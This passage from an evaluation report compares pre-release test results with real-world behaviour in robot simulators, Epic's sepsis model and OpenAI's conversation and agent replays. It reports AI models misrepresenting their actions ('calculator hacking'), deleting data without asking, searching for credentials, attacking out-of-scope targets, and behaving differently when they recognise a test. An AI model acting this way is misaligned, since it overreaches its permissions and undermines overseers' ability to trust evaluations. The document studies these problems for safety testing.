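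Other countries might not wait. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states could then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. A 60-day wait is short enough for the United States to adopt alone, but if Lifland is right, most of the danger would remain.

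In its basic form, Wang's rule sets a minimum testing period but no pass mark. Amodei would let a government agency extend that period substantially. Without such a power, a company could deploy a model the day the period ended, even if testers had found a serious fault, unless another rule prevented it.

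## How well test results predict behaviour after release

All the gates described so far depend on the assumption that a model will behave after release roughly as it did in the test. To check this, somebody has to record what the test results predicted and compare it with what the model did after release.

### Simulators and the limits of a correct ranking

One way to judge a simulator is to ask whether it ranks systems in the same order as real trials do. That is useful, but weaker than predicting how often each system fails. Suppose a team tests three robot controllers on picking up objects, with these invented success rates:

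| Controller | In the simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 30% |

The simulator ranks the three controllers correctly, and the correlation between the columns is 1, so a team that only wanted to pick the best one could rely on it. But a gate that required 80% success in the simulator would release all three, even though the best one fails four times in ten in reality. A relative limit has a similar problem. B is 5 points worse than A in the simulator and 10 points worse in reality, so a limit that allowed a 5-point drop in the simulator would allow a 10-point drop in reality.

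The team could calculate a correction from these paired trials, but would have no particular reason to trust it for a new gripper or a new kind of object.

Paired trials can also check the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes in simulation and then makes unsafe contact. Matching its simulated contact forces to real ones would not reveal a timing error, or a fault that an attacker planted to appear only when the robot sees a particular object.

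### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Tests on past patients can mislead even though they use real data. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The systematic review later combined three outside studies and reported an AUC of 0.65.

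Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The researcher didn't think Epic had analysed its data wrongly. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by predicting what they knew.

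Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting when each system turned it on. Epic had measured an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests at three sites.

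| Live result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, every prediction counted | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Cut-off score that finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues call the live AUCs consistent with Epic's figures, which is fair as a rough summary, although only Oregon's result falls inside Epic's range. The cut-offs carried over much less well. If all four had used Oregon's cut-off of 29, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its cases and Emory more than 60%.

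The old version kept running silently, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site. Epic's tests therefore correctly predicted which version would do better, but a hospital couldn't have used them to work out its own accuracy or its best cut-off.

The figure in the second row of the table is lower because the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and an early or repeated alarm may be useless even if the patient eventually develops sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a larger gap for the same version at another site, with an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one when counted per prediction, far more than a hospital would have expected from the per-stay figure alone.

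The live figures may also overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts could also have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis, because the study counted only those for whom staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to do both. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

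### Replaying real conversations

Developers of language models can get closer to real use, because they have records of what people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI turns these records into forecasts:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying details.
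2. Cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
3. Have the candidate write the next reply.
4. Count each kind of misbehaviour with a fixed automated grader, and use the result as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

They tried this on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Here are four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

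| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across three releases, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others.

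The forecasts were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and the replay got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right, about as many as would be expected by chance.

However, the replay didn't beat the simplest forecast for GPT-5.4, that no rate would change. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. That is little help before release, because a team doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot.

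The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, and these beat neither the no-change forecast nor the usual test by a statistically significant margin. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the method and registered new forecasts. They then found two mistakes in the comparison figures. With those corrected, the replay beat the usual test (p = 0.047), but they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

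#### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Such an error could mean that users had started asking different things, or that the test environment differed from the real one. To find out which, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come mainly from the environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had been generating the test replies with different software from what it uses to serve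 users, and has since fixed this.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's records. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, WildChat gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester could use it to spot large differences between models, but would need better data for a close comparison.

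Like fixed attack sets, a replay can miss rare failures. A disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated piece of work and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

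Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. That is 53% fewer, but the counts are so small that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent. Astra did, however, search for passwords and keys more often than Sol.

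The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either model's measured rate of misbehaviour, since both worked in the same simulated environment. But if the simulator makes misbehaviour rarer for both, Astra can behave better than the other model and still misbehave more often in practice than the 34 flags suggest. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about use by its own staff and warns that outside use will differ.

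### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of this, using three methods:

| Sign of recognition | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, calls the material a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
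| The model's reasoning considers how somebody will grade or monitor it | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues that testers can remove fairly easily, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that training against scheming raised the share of test runs in which OpenAI's models mentioned being evaluated, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Misbehaviour also fell, and Apollo suspects this was partly because the models recognised the tests. Experiments that alter a model's awareness of the test provide more direct evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*,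 reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when researchers increased it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

Models are showing more awareness of being tested in at least some tests. In the coding replay, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In Apollo's own tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo had only three days to test the model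 and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

A model that recognises a test could also seem more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often considered in its reasoning that the targets might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute is running follow-up experiments because models in past incidents have wrongly described real systems as simulated.

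### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When live results differ from the test, the right repair depends on the cause. Each cause calls for its own check:

| Cause | Example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | Tests are much shorter than real tasks | Compare the length and type of test cases with those in limited, monitored use |
| Faulty simulation | Simulated contact is gentler than real contact | Repeat some of the same trials on the real robot |
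| Different serving system | Test replies come from different software | Replay the released model's own traffic to it and compare the rates |
| Changed user behaviour | Alerts lead doctors to order more cultures | Make a shadow run first, then compare orders before and after people see the alerts |
| Test recognition | The model spots an exam-style question | Measure recognition in both the test and real use |
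| Different scoring | Billing codes define sepsis in one study only | Score the same cases under both definitions |

Conditions missing from a test are hard to find in advance because the testers didn't think of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved badly during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test can't show.

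Serving systems are easier to check. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that tests changed software before release by replaying captured user requests. The software runs separately but can call realistic copies of the services it depends on, or a small designated part of the real ones if copies would cost too much. One group of these test systems handled billions of requests a day using less than 1% of the corresponding capacity. Over 90 days, its programs crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the ones serving users. This shows that a realistic test can stay contained at that scale, but not how many of the faults would otherwise have reached users. Harbormaster's shadow run caught the same kind of fault, caused by a planted bug.

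Scoring errors can look like changes in the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's low score on a hate-speech test was caused by requests to translate offensive text, which the company's rules allow. Someone should read a sample of the flagged cases before attributing a low score to the model.

### What practitioners learn only in production

The 13 practitioners interviewed by Shome and colleagues consistently said that nothing replaces checking a model in production. They doubted that invented data could adequately test a model, because it lacks the scale and variety of real data. One runs A/B tests and "interleaving experiments", which mix the results of two models to see which ones users prefer. Another described code that worked on a local computer but ran under a different version of Python in production.

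Some of the worst faults had little to do with the model. At one company, developers didn't tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then produced wrong data without an error message, and a practitioner thought it could have cost "close to millions of euros". Testing the model before release would not have caught this, because the fault was in the data the model received. The company later added automatic alerts.

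Live checks aren't always possible, however. One practitioner's team isn't allowed to store sensitive client data, so it has to rely on complaints and other user feedback. A model can also shape the data used to judge and retrain it. To deal with this, one team marks the traffic that no model has handled and retrains only on that.

These experiences come from a small group of people, all based in Europe and recruited through the researchers' professional networks and social media. They show why teams distrust their tests, but not how often models that passed later failed.

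### The missing comparison

A test that predicts failures well may not prevent any if nobody acts on the result. Researchers would have to compare similar organisations with and without a binding gate to find out what the gate adds, and none of the studies above does this. A simple comparison could mislead, because a company that adopts a strict gate may already be more careful. Differences between manufacturers complicate the studies of medical-device recalls in a similar way.

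A large company could run a fairer experiment by introducing binding gates to its product teams in random order. Every team would run the same tests, but only teams with binding gates would have to hold back a release that failed. The company could then compare serious incidents, withdrawn releases and days of delay between the two groups. It would need many releases, since serious incidents are rare, and it should exclude products where ignoring a failed test could seriously hurt someone.

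It is also hard to detect when a gate has wrongly blocked a model. Williams and colleagues can check a forecast only if OpenAI releases the model, so they can't tell whether blocking a candidate was right. The hospital group could partly solve this by running its blocked X-ray candidate in shadow mode at hospital D. If the candidate again missed far more urgent cases than the incumbent, the group would have evidence that blocking it was right.
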